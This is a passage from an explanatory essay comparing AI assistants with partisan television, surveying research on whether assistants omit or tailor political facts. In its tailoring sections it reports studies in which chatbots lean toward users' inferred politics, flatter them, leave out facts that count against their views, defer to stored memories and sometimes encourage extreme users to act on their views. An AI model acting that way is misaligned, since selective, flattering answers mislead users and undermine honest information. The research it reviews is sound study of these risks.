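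Doing research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and which tool they used made almost no difference. In the statistical model, the benefit of doing research was 0.26, while the difference between assistant and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar result in the United States, where people who looked up crime rates and vaccine safety learned about as much with ChatGPT as with Google.

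This is reassuring about false claims but less informative about omissions, because a knowledge test detects a missing fact only if the researchers thought to ask about it. The listener who heard eight of the ten facts about the governor's flood response could answer every question about those eight correctly and still be far too confident.

Some evidence suggests that AI text can shift people's opinions even when they learn more from it. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generating the Past* that people who read AI summaries of history did better on factual tests than people who read Wikipedia articles. The same team also found that readers of GPT-4o's default summaries expressed more liberal opinions.

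Luettgau and colleagues also measured political views. People became more progressive on the topics they researched, again by nearly the same amount with an assistant as with a search engine. The evidence on these topics may tend to support progressive positions, or search results and assistants may share a slant, which would not be surprising since models learn from the web. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no group received a complete account for comparison. It does provide evidence against the idea that the assistants added a slant beyond what people would have found by searching.

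In a further experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed beliefs or views more than ordinary GPT-4o did. This is hard to reconcile with Fisher and colleagues' results. Aldahoul and colleagues found their largest effects on immigration and the police, which makes it less likely that the results differ because people are harder to influence on familiar topics than on covenant marriage. A better explanation may be that the experiments measured different things, since people can redirect a budget or change their support for a policy without changing their ratings of particular factual statements. The instructions may also have been weaker in one study than in the other.

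### Minutes with an assistant, weeks of television

The Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN saw about 23 hours of it in total, while participants in the assistant experiments spent minutes with an assistant.

| Experiment | Exposure | Compared with | When measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broockman and Kalla | About 23 hours over four weeks | Usual viewing, mostly Fox | Three days after payments ended, and two months after |
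| Luettgau and colleagues | About 18 minutes | About 20 minutes of web search | Same session |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Just under 4 minutes per question | No chat | Same session |
| Fisher and colleagues | About five messages | A neutral model | Same session |
| Shu and colleagues | Two short summaries | Wikipedia text | Same session |

Dividing effect by time is not a meaningful way to compare assistants with partisan news. Aldahoul and colleagues found a 5-point shift after less than 4 minutes, while the CNN group's factual beliefs about the pandemic moved by 5 or 6 points after 23 hours. By that calculation, an assistant would seem to be more than 300 times as powerful per minute.

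The 5 points for the assistant are a rise in the chance of agreeing with a model about a policy, whereas the 5 or 6 points for CNN are a rise in belief in particular facts. Researchers often convert mismatched scales to standard deviations, but a standard deviation depends on how much the people in a study differ from each other. The same change of mind will therefore tend to look larger in a uniform group, such as committed Fox viewers, than in a sample of the whole country.

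Timing also weakens the comparison. Participants in the assistant experiments gave their opinions within minutes of getting the answer, whereas Broockman and Kalla waited at least three days to ask. Nobody knows how much of the 5-point shift would have lasted that long.

Each result also depends on what the comparison group watched or read. CNN's effect is measured against people who kept watching a channel with the opposite slant, and GPT-4o's against people who read an encyclopedia. If Shu and colleagues had compared their liberal summaries with their conservative ones, the gap would have been 0.31, three times the figure for the default summaries, without any change to the summaries themselves.

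Finally, an experiment assigns people an exposure that they would otherwise choose for themselves. The Fox viewers already spent many hours a week watching political television, while political conversations with assistants are often more practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that a substantial share of them involve working with documents and institutions, such as drafting, translating and summarising. Schaul cites a March 2026 survey in which nearly half of Americans said they occasionally use AI for news, though few use it to understand politics directly. Karell has suggested that small effects might accumulate over many conversations. They might also fade between conversations, as the effect of CNN did, and a one-session experiment can't show which happens.

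Each of these experiments changes the choice of facts together with the wording, the amount of information or the advice, so none isolates the effect of omission. As with the Fox broadcasts, isolating it would take two copies of the same answer, one without the facts that favour one side. Neutral material of the same length would have to replace those facts, because otherwise people might be reacting to a shorter answer. A third group could read an answer with the same number of facts removed from each side, which would show whether it matters which side the missing facts favour or only how many are missing. Enke's experiment with hidden numbers has roughly this structure, but its participants knew that the computer was hiding something.

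## What changes when the audience has not sorted itself by politics?

Outside experiments that pay Fox viewers to watch CNN, people choose their own channels and tend to choose ones that share their politics, a habit researchers call selective exposure. This limits a partisan outlet's power because its audience mostly agrees with it already and has little room to shift further toward its views. But it also adds to the outlet's power by keeping that audience away from rival outlets that would supply the facts it leaves out.

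The governor's flood response shows how much an audience's starting point matters. Suppose a supporter, an undecided person and an opponent each hear only the five favourable facts, and all three accept the report without question.

| Listener | Belief beforehand | After all ten facts | After the five favourable facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporter | 97% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 97% |
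| Opponent | 3% | 3% | 50% |

The omission lowers accuracy by 3 points for the supporter and by 47 for each of the others. In practice the opponent would probably distrust the source, so the undecided listener is most at risk.

A channel can still do harm when its audience already agrees with it, because omitting facts can also stop people from changing their minds. If the only news about the governor were five unfavourable facts, hearing them would take the supporter from 97% to 50%. A channel that reported none of them would keep the supporter at 97%.

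### Who watches partisan television

People remember their own viewing badly, so surveys are a poor way to find out who watches what. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) instead linked viewing records from Nielsen's household panel, cable boxes and smart televisions to voter registration or survey data. They found that about 15% of Americans watched more than eight hours of partisan television a month. That is roughly half an hour on four nights a week, as Dolan (2025) notes in *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought*.

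The audience for partisan news was less partisan than the theory of selective exposure suggests. Over half of it consisted of weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party. Lempinen (2023), in *Love Fox?*, reports from an earlier version of the research that 32% of Fox viewers called themselves strong Republicans and another 42% ranged from weaker Republicans to independents. PoliSciData's *One in Seven Americans Watch Partisan TV Heavily* puts the share of viewers whose party matches their channel at about two-thirds. These figures are compatible because a weak Republican who watches Fox counts as both a weak partisan and a match.

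Broockman and Kalla think many of these people come for the hosts, the visuals or the drama, and then keep watching out of habit. They rarely watch anything else. Among registered Republicans who watched more than eight hours of Fox a month, only 13% also watched at least one hour of national broadcast news. The equivalent figure for Democrats who watched CNN and MSNBC was 36%. In both parties, fewer than 10% watched four hours of the other side's channels. Even viewers who didn't share their channel's politics mostly stuck to that one channel.

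Selective exposure protects people from partisan television less than many scholars had assumed, but it still cuts them off from rival outlets. Broockman told Lempinen that this was "what may be the worst possible world in regard to selective exposure".

Some of the television records covered whole households, so a Democrat who shares a television with a Republican may be counted as a Fox viewer. The data also left out radio, print and the internet, where viewers might find the missing facts or more of the same. Kim and Carlson (2026), in *Assessing Fox News Exposure Across Platforms*, found that about a quarter of Americans report using Fox in some form, and that about half of those use more than one platform to reach it. Fox's YouTube channel over-represents its prime-time opinion shows, so someone who follows Fox on both television and YouTube may get a more partisan selection than the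 television records show.

The Fox viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN were atypical of Fox's audience. Nearly all were Republicans, and they reported watching roughly seven times the threshold used here for heavy viewing. An ordinary Fox viewer may have weaker opinions that could shift further in either direction.

### Whom partisan news persuades

Viewing records can't show whether the channels change anyone's mind. Most experiments can, but they assign people news that many of them would never have chosen. *Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019) combined choice with assignment.

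The researchers first asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions, half of the participants chose an article and the other half received one at random. The Fox and MSNBC articles were about legalising marijuana and were nearly identical, except that Fox's opposed legalisation and MSNBC's supported it. The Food Network's articles were about grocery shopping. Everyone then answered ten questions about marijuana and drugs, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most permissive) to 1 (most opposed).

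When people could choose, partisans tended to pick the channel that matched their politics. Among Republicans, 61% picked Fox and 12% picked MSNBC. Democrats were less one-sided, with 45% picking MSNBC and 24% picking Fox. People with no party preference most often picked the Food Network, at 42%.

The random half shows what the articles did to each kind of reader.

| Source the reader preferred | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
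| --- | --- |
| Food Network | 0.04 more opposed |
| Fox | 0.035 more opposed |
| MSNBC | 0.018 more opposed (not statistically significant) |

One article moved the Food Network group by 0.04, about a quarter of the 0.16 gap between people who chose Fox and people who chose MSNBC. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues stress that partisan news affected this group most consistently, but the effect on people who chose Fox was nearly as large, at 0.035. The safer conclusion is that people who weren't looking for politics were about as easy to persuade as Fox's own readers.

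Even that is tentative. Between 81% and 84% of the people who could choose picked the source they had named earlier, and the researchers calculated that fairly small differences between stated and real preferences could eliminate the effects on opinion. *Media Measurement Matters* (Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, used behavioural data to classify people and found that those with more polarised news diets changed their attitudes only a little, mainly in response to sources they agreed with. That fits poorly with the CNN experiment, though a month of television is much more exposure than a short article.

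The articles also argued openly for or against legalisation, so although the experiment is evidence about whose views one-sided news can change, it doesn't show that missing facts changed them.

### Who asks assistants about politics

Most people who use an assistant come for something other than politics, so they are more like the Food Network group than a channel's loyal viewers. In an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans, about two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, compared with more than seven in ten for traditional media and a similar share for social media (Shin, 2026, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*).

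Only a third of those chatbot users, or about 7% of all Americans, said they had used one to find information about politics. More had used one to learn new skills (46%) or check current events (44%), although current events can be hard to separate from politics.

The most useful figures here show, for each party, the share of people who had used each source for political information in the past week.

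| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional media | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| Social media | 79% | 72% | 73% |
| AI chatbots | 19% | 22% | 20% |

Democrats and Republicans also differ more in their trust of traditional media than in their trust of chatbots. More than half of Democrats trust political information from traditional media most of the time, compared with roughly a quarter of Republicans, but only about one in ten people in any party trust chatbots that much.

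Equal use by both parties doesn't prove that they use the same assistants, and a few companies market theirs to one political side. But the current market allows little political sorting. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* puts ChatGPT's audience at roughly 900 million people a week, far too many to share one political outlook.

Shin's figures also show that more than half of Americans say they almost never trust assistants on politics. This weakens one step in the argument for treating assistants like channels, the assumption that people largely trust them. However, many of those people may not use assistants at all, and distrust is limited protection anyway, since the Fox viewers learned from CNN without coming to like it. Young adults use assistants most and trust them most. Among people under 30, 27% had got political information from a chatbot in the past week and 17% trusted it, compared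 with 11% and 6% of people aged 65 and over.

The survey is more than a year old, and use has probably grown since.

Because their audience hasn't sorted itself by politics, assistants reach more people whose minds aren't made up, which makes an omission more powerful. But choosing an assistant doesn't mean avoiding its rivals in the way that choosing Fox usually means avoiding CNN. Most Americans still get political information from traditional or social media every week, so an assistant's users have a fair chance of learning elsewhere what it leaves out.

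### The case that assistants converge

That chance is smaller if every assistant leaves out the same facts and people come to rely on assistants for most of what they know. In early 2026, several writers argued that assistants are converging on one picture of the world, and most of these writers welcomed it.

The philosopher Dan Williams made the case in an essay called "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates to 3 March. Social media, he argues, took influence away from experts and gave it to the public. Large language models, the technology behind assistants, reverse this: "They shift influence back towards expert opinion", in a passage quoted by Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

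The Argument gives several reasons to expect this. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the leading models. They train on much of the same text, and newspapers, Wikipedia and scientific journals make up a far larger share of it than of the internet as a whole. They hire from the same few thousand researchers. They also train their models to follow mainstream expert opinion and avoid fringe positions.

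Matthews gives an example in *Pro-social media*. After an American immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had tried to run him over. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and many of the people in the argument were conservatives. Grok answered that she had not, and that the agent wasn't justified in using lethal force. Matthews says that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. A partisan channel would have had good commercial reasons to give its audience a more welcome answer.

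John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society to test how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations. His *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reports that the chatbots differed subtly but all nudged people away from the most extreme positions.

The argument is more convincing about plain facts than about political judgements. Matthews's main example is a question about what a video shows. On contested policies, the models in the *Washington Post*'s test differed too widely to give one shared picture.

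UnHerd (2026) called Burn-Murdoch's analysis questionable at best. He did the work in about a week, so it can't show that anyone's opinions changed for long. A nudge towards the centre is also weak evidence that the answers left out nothing important, because an answer can make someone more moderate by omitting the best facts for a radical position.

Matthews's biggest doubt about his own theory concerns sycophancy. If assistants adapt to what each user wants to hear, they could polarise people again. He suspects that this happens mostly to a minority of users after long conversations, but says he doesn't know. Brady and Finkel, who have spent years studying what polarises Americans, reject the hopeful view altogether in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*.

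Williams makes fairly modest claims. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he expects the effect only at the margin. Another Hvylya article on the essay reports that he acknowledges that experts are often biased and wrong, and that society could lose some of its diversity of views.

That last concern matters most for omission. If assistants converged, they would have less reason to withhold facts for one party's benefit, but their users would all miss the same things. Matthews finds a precedent in American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts, which relied heavily on official sources and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Viewers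 who switched to NBC were unlikely to find that perspective there either.

### State media in the training data

Assistants can share a slant that no company chose. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one such slant to state control of the media.

Researchers took about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had either scripted or selected for an official app, and searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train language models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that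 blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested commercial models indirectly. They gave each model the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests the text was in their training data.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes answers by giving a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so training on Chinese news doesn't fully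 explain the result.

Commercial models showed a matching pattern. GPT-3.5 described China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found the same kind of difference using questions from real users. They then compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Models answering in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free, though this result is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies could have another explanation, but they argue that state influence best explains all six.

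Most of these tests measured how favourable an answer was, not whether it left out facts. The extra training also added state text, whereas censorship removes criticism. Waight and colleagues name both as ways for states to shape the data, but their evidence is much more direct for adding state text.

The findings also imply a limit on convergence. The Argument describes how Kelsey Piper asked three chatbots the same 15 questions and found that they expressed liberal values in every language she tried. Models could well be consistent across languages about values but not about particular governments, since newspapers and books in many languages discuss values, while a single state may dominate what people write about its government. People who ask in Chinese would then share one set of gaps in their information, and people who ask in English would share another.

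### Opposed gaps and shared gaps

In the flood example, suppose half of the public hears only the five favourable facts and the other half hears only the five unfavourable ones. One half is 97% sure that the governor did well and the other is 3% sure, so everyone is 47 points away from the 50% that the full evidence supports, but the average belief is right. If everyone instead asks an assistant and hears five facts for the governor and three against, each person is 80% sure that the governor did well. They are all closer to the truth than before, and they agree, but the average belief is now 30 points too high.

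When two camps are misinformed in opposite directions, their errors can partly cancel out in an election, though real camps are rarely evenly matched, whereas a shared error pushes the whole electorate the same way. But opposed errors also do harm that doesn't show up in an average, because people who believe contradictory things about the same flood will find it hard to trust each other or agree on what to do next.

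The chance of correction also differs. When Fox played down the virus, the missing facts were on CNN every night. Few Fox viewers saw them there, but a relative or a politician could still bring them up. If everyone relied on similar assistants, fewer people would know the missing facts and be able to pass them on. Some evidence suggests people are moving in that direction. The Argument cites a Pew study from March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when Google showed an AI summary, and ended their browsing session after 26% of such searches, compared with 16% of searches without one.

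Switching from one assistant to another may still reveal gaps, as watching CNN for a month did for the Fox viewers. But switching would not recover a fact that censors had removed from the web before either company collected its training data.

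## Can an assistant leave out different facts for different people?

Assistants can converge on one picture of the world only if each gives everyone roughly the same answer. But an assistant often has clues about a user's politics, so it could leave out one fact for a conservative and a different one for a liberal. This would be tailoring, which means giving users different content based on what a system knows or infers about them.

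### Why one broadcast limits omission

A channel's loyal viewers, doubters and critics all watch the same programme, so an omission that suits one group may put off another. Suppose a source wants two people, Ana and Ben, to approve of how the governor handled the flood. Three facts matter to them:

- The governor ignored an early warning, which both of them dislike.
- The governor taxed large properties to compensate victims, which Ana likes and Ben dislikes.
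- The governor suspended environmental rules to rebuild the levees faster, which Ben likes and Ana dislikes.

Each of them starts with a 50% chance of approving, and each fact doubles or halves the odds.

| What the source reports | Ana approves | Ben approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three facts | 33% | 33% |
| The tax and the suspended rules | 50% | 50% |
| Only the tax | 67% | 33% |
| Only the suspended rules | 33% | 67% |
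| The tax to Ana, the suspended rules to Ben | 67% | 67% |

A broadcaster can move both people from 33% to 50% by leaving out the warning. Leaving out anything more would persuade one but lose the other. A source that talks to them separately can leave out different facts for each and move both to 67%, twice as far from the 33% they would reach with all the facts.

A source gains the most from private answers when its audience is politically mixed, as an assistant's is. It would gain nothing if everyone in the audience were like Ben.

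Economists distinguish between public and private persuasion. In both, a sender chooses what to reveal to people who know the sender's strategy and reason perfectly. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) defines the public case as one in which everyone receives the same signal. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) describes the private case, in which the sender informs each person separately. In Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko's influential 2019 analysis of private persuasion, each person sees only their own signal and decides whether to adopt something.

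Sending each person a separate message can help the sender even when the people are this careful. Suppose a sender needs one of two committee members to back a plan. The plan has a one-in-three chance of being good, and each member will back it only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good.

With a public message, the sender's best strategy is to recommend the plan whenever it is good and half the time when it is bad. A recommended plan is then 50% likely to be good, so both members back it. The sender recommends the plan two-thirds of the time.

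With private messages, the sender recommends a good plan to both members. When the plan is bad, the sender tosses a coin and recommends it to only one of them. Each member still hears a recommendation for half of the bad plans, so each has just enough reason to follow it, but now at least one member backs every plan.

The members could defeat this strategy by comparing messages, since two recommendations would mean the plan is good and one would mean it is bad. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies what a sender can still achieve when private messages leak. Comparing messages would help Ana and Ben less. Each would learn the fact the other had heard and return to 50%, but neither would find out about the warning.

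### How tailoring can arise without a plan

The sender in these models wants a particular outcome. An assistant's maker may not care what users think of any governor, but the assistant could still end up tailoring its answers.

An assistant can learn a user's politics most simply when the user states an opinion or identifies as conservative. Wording can also reveal a user's politics, since people who write "illegal immigrants" tend to hold different views on immigration from people who write "undocumented migrants."

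Memory carries these clues from one conversation into the next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all store information about a user. Assistants usually add these stored notes as text to the start of each new conversation (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *PersistBench*). The model may therefore read a remark the user made about abortion in March before it answers their question about taxes in June.

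Training can teach a model to act on such clues. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of answers, and *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) notes that people tend to reward replies that echo their own sentiments. Ratings probably discourage omission even less than they discourage flattery, because raters can't mark an answer down for leaving out a fact they've never heard of.

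*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model of an AI that has more information than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The AI therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable tilt, but they still learn less because the advice responds less to the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake some of it for information about the facts.

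Ratings could also make whole products diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates what happens if liberals and conservatives choose different models, so that each model learns from one side's feedback. The result would resemble cable television more than private tailoring. It also depends on users sorting themselves politically between assistants, which they have done little so far.

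### What ChatGPT and Grok did with different users

The best-known test of tailoring in commercial chatbots comes from *AI Pandering* (March 2026), by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues at Vanderbilt University. The team had AI programs play users with different political outlooks and hold conversations of several turns with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology.

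The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They adjusted how much they agreed with users and validated them, and they recommended ideologically different news sources to different users. The effect appeared early in conversations and was strongest for users with extreme views. The chatbots sometimes went on to encourage users to act on those views in the real world.

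None of these measures missing facts. An assistant can agree warmly with someone and still mention everything that counts against them. The audit also found that the chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, but users on both sides had still heard those facts.

An assistant comes closest to leaving out different facts for different people when it recommends different news outlets to them, because each person can then miss what their outlet leaves out. This happens only if people follow the recommendation.

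### A study that measured missing facts

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested for omission more directly. They used an AI model to write 450 short news items, each containing evidence for a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. One item reported that after air-quality standards were tightened, new renewable energy investments rose 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose 12%.

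The researchers then asked 13 models to comment on the items in no more than 200 words. Some prompts described the user's political group, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives", a category from the Pew Research Center. Others gave the user's personal opinion on the news, and a third set included both. A panel of three AI judges recorded whether each answer left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's.

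| What the prompt revealed about the user | Answers that left out one side |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9% |
| Political identity | 20% |
| An opinion | 28% |
| Both | 39% |

When the prompt contained both identity and opinion information, answers leaned about as far as they did with the stronger of the two alone. But the omission rate rose by 30 points, the sum of the separate increases for identity (11 points) and opinion (19 points). A test that measured only lean would have missed most of this increase.

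The table doesn't show which side's facts the models left out. Most models leaned towards the opinion they were given, and in the opinion-only condition, answers that left out one side tended to shift further. So the models probably left out facts the user would have found inconvenient, though Kimi K2.5 generally leaned against the user's stated opinion.

Some models responded more to a user's political label than to the opinion the user expressed. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to the label tended to respond least to the opinion. A person could therefore get an answer that suits a view they don't hold, and a test in which users only state opinions would make some of the most label-sensitive models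 look fairly robust.

This study is the strongest evidence for tailored omission, but its setup was artificial. The prompt contained the full news item, so a real user would already have had the facts the model left out. The prompt also asked for an opinion, which invites a one-sided answer more than a factual question does. Most of the 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, rather than the ones behind the most popular assistants. When people rated 100 of the answers for political lean, their scores correlated only moderately with the AI judges' scores (0.63).

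### Selection in a real ChatGPT account

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic views on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They entered these views through its memory or through custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. They then started new conversations and asked eight questions on other subjects. Most of the questions had many possible correct answers, so they could see which ones ChatGPT selected.

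When two users with custom instructions asked ChatGPT for the world's three biggest problems, it gave the Democrat climate change, inequality and authoritarianism. It gave the Republican geopolitical conflict, economic inequality, and technological disruption and misinformation. The Democrat's list left out war, and the Republican's left out climate change. This resembles agenda setting as much as omission, since both users probably already knew about both problems.

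ChatGPT tailored other answers much less. Its choice of news stories had no clear relationship with the user's politics, and it gave all the users similar answers about how climate change affects the world. ChatGPT may tailor its answers more when users ask what matters most than when they ask what is true.

Even the differences in the lists could be partly chance, because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the researchers asked most questions only once per condition. They also measured how much vocabulary the answers shared. The average overlap was 0.23 between answers to two versions of the Republican user, one with memory and one with custom instructions, and 0.24 between answers to the Republican and Democratic users. By this measure, ChatGPT's answers to the same Republican user differed about as much as its answers to users from opposite parties.

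### Wording, biography and memory

Larger studies have tested each kind of clue separately, but they measured which side a model took or how far it deferred to the user. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms. Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, but in 4.2% for the three closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When the closed models answered in their own words, as they would for an ordinary user, the figure was 1.2%.

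The researchers also gave the models a short biography of the user. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the open-weight models. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. At least when choosing from a fixed list of responses, the models responded much more to politics the user stated than to demographics that might suggest the user's politics.

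Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. If an assistant refused to answer one side more often, its users would get unequal information, though they could at least see that it had refused.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases where stored memories might make an answer less objective. The median model failed in 97.8% of them by deferring to the user's beliefs or identity when it should have answered neutrally. Even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed in 59%.

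These figures are weak evidence of how often memory distorts ordinary answers. The researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They generated three answers for each case and counted the case as a failure if any answer was bad. Under this rule, a model that gave bad answers at random half the time would fail 87.5% of cases. Only 40 of the 200 cases were ideological. Failures dropped substantially when the researchers turned memory off, so memory was a cause. However, the judges scored deference to the user and did not count missing facts.

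*MemBubble* (2026) is more relevant to what an assistant leaves out, because it examines how an assistant's memory of a user narrows the range of its answers to open-ended tasks. Narrower answers could omit relevant considerations, but they could also just reflect what the user asked for in the past.

### Evidence against simple pandering

If models generally told people what they wanted to hear, giving a model more personal information about a user should make it agree with more of that user's mistakes. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested this with about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on philosophy and law. The simulated user said they strongly believed a wrong answer. Half of the time, the prompt also described the user's age, education, income and personality.

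When the user insisted on the error but the model had no personal description of them, accuracy fell by an average of about 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding the description did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with the error in philosophy, or seven of the nine in law. One of the exceptions, Mistral Small, agreed with the error less often with the description (57%) than without it (68%).

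In personal advice, the descriptions of users made most models warmer and more likely to challenge them. Judges compared pairs of answers written with and without the description, and picked the personalised answer as more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. An assistant can therefore become more validating without becoming less critical. This affects how to read *AI Pandering*, because a friendly tone isn't evidence that an assistant left out facts.

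The results for debates were less reassuring. Models became more open to the user's position when they were given a personal description of the user, although the judges measured openness mainly by hedging and other signs of lower confidence. Only one model was tested in ten-round arguments. It didn't abandon its position more often when it was given only a description, but it did when the user's arguments drew heavily on personal experience.

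The factual test is limited as evidence about political omission in two ways. The descriptions contained no political views, even though Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that stated ideology is the detail that most affects models' responses. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not choose which facts to include.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues present a different challenge to the idea that assistants simply pander to users. They replayed 5,376 debates between real people on Debate.org to open-weight models. By the fifth turn, the models accepted the arguments of 39% of left-leaning users but only 16% of right-leaning users. The gap persisted when both opponents took part in the same conversation. In a further experiment with simulated users, it remained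 when left- and right-leaning users defended the same position.

So a model may accommodate some users much more than others. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu saw something similar when they tried to give ChatGPT their Republican user's memories. It countered the user's opposition to diversity programmes through 20 prompts and stored the view only when they told it to remember. If this pattern extends to facts, left-leaning users would hear fewer inconvenient ones than right-leaning users. But Elbouanani and colleagues largely erased or reversed the pattern by training models further on political articles from Grokipedia, an AI-written online encyclopedia.

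### Is tailored omission demonstrated?

Researchers have shown that models adapt their stance, confidence and recommended sources to a user's politics. Fu and colleagues found that models can also leave out one side's facts more often when they know the user's views. Nobody has shown that a popular assistant does this when people ask it for facts they don't already have. It remains plausible, most of all for open questions about priorities and least for questions with a single correct answer.

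A direct test would start with a list of the important facts on each side of a question. Researchers would put the same question to an assistant many times for liberal and conservative users and count how often each group received each fact. Without the repetition, ordinary variation between answers could look like tailoring.

These studies of tailoring used simulated users, so even a clear result would not show whether the missing facts change what people believe. Luettgau and colleagues tested real people and found that a supportive version of GPT-4o changed beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. But agreement may mostly keep people's beliefs from changing, and an experiment lasting a few minutes is unlikely to detect that.

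Companies could reduce the risk by letting less personal information reach the model, but the model would then miss some information that helps. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely matched the question, the failure rate for deferring to users fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about elections, suggests another approach (Fortune, 2025). Cen thinks it could be better for an assistant to begin with a fairly generic political answer and let the conversation shape what follows. Everyone would then start from similar facts, but what they learned after that would depend on what they thought to ask.

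## Do the user's own questions and follow-ups recover what was left out?

A broadcaster chooses the subject of its programme, whereas people using an AI assistant choose the subject themselves and can ask follow-up questions. Both differences give users some protection against omissions, but a badly worded first question can also cause one.

### Who chooses the topic

An assistant that only responds to questions cannot keep bringing up one subject, the way Fox did with violent protests in September 2020. It lacks most of a broadcaster's power to set the agenda, but it still controls what goes into each answer.

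The topics people bring to assistants are very different from those a partisan channel covers. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations. Its largest collection was WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to release. About 19% of WildChat's political conversations were about policy and legislation, another 19% were about government services, and less than 5% were about elections. Across all the collections, nearly two-thirds of political messages asked for information or an explanation.

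Users choose what to ask an assistant, but they can only ask about things they have heard of, so news outlets keep some power to set the agenda. A CNN viewer who never learned of the Abraham Accords has no reason to ask an assistant about them. Open questions also let the assistant choose some of the topics, as when Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT for the world's three biggest problems.

The main exception is a digest that an assistant sends unasked. In September 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, which sent some paying customers five to ten cards a day with personalised news, research and other updates (Bloomberg, *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing*, 2025). The feature drew its topics from stored memories, feedback on earlier cards, connected apps, and "News & trends", according to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*.

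OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it was retiring Pulse and pointed users to scheduled tasks instead. Schwartz (2026) describes using such tasks for a daily briefing in *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning*. The user now has to request the briefing once and can name subjects for it, but ChatGPT still selects the items each morning.

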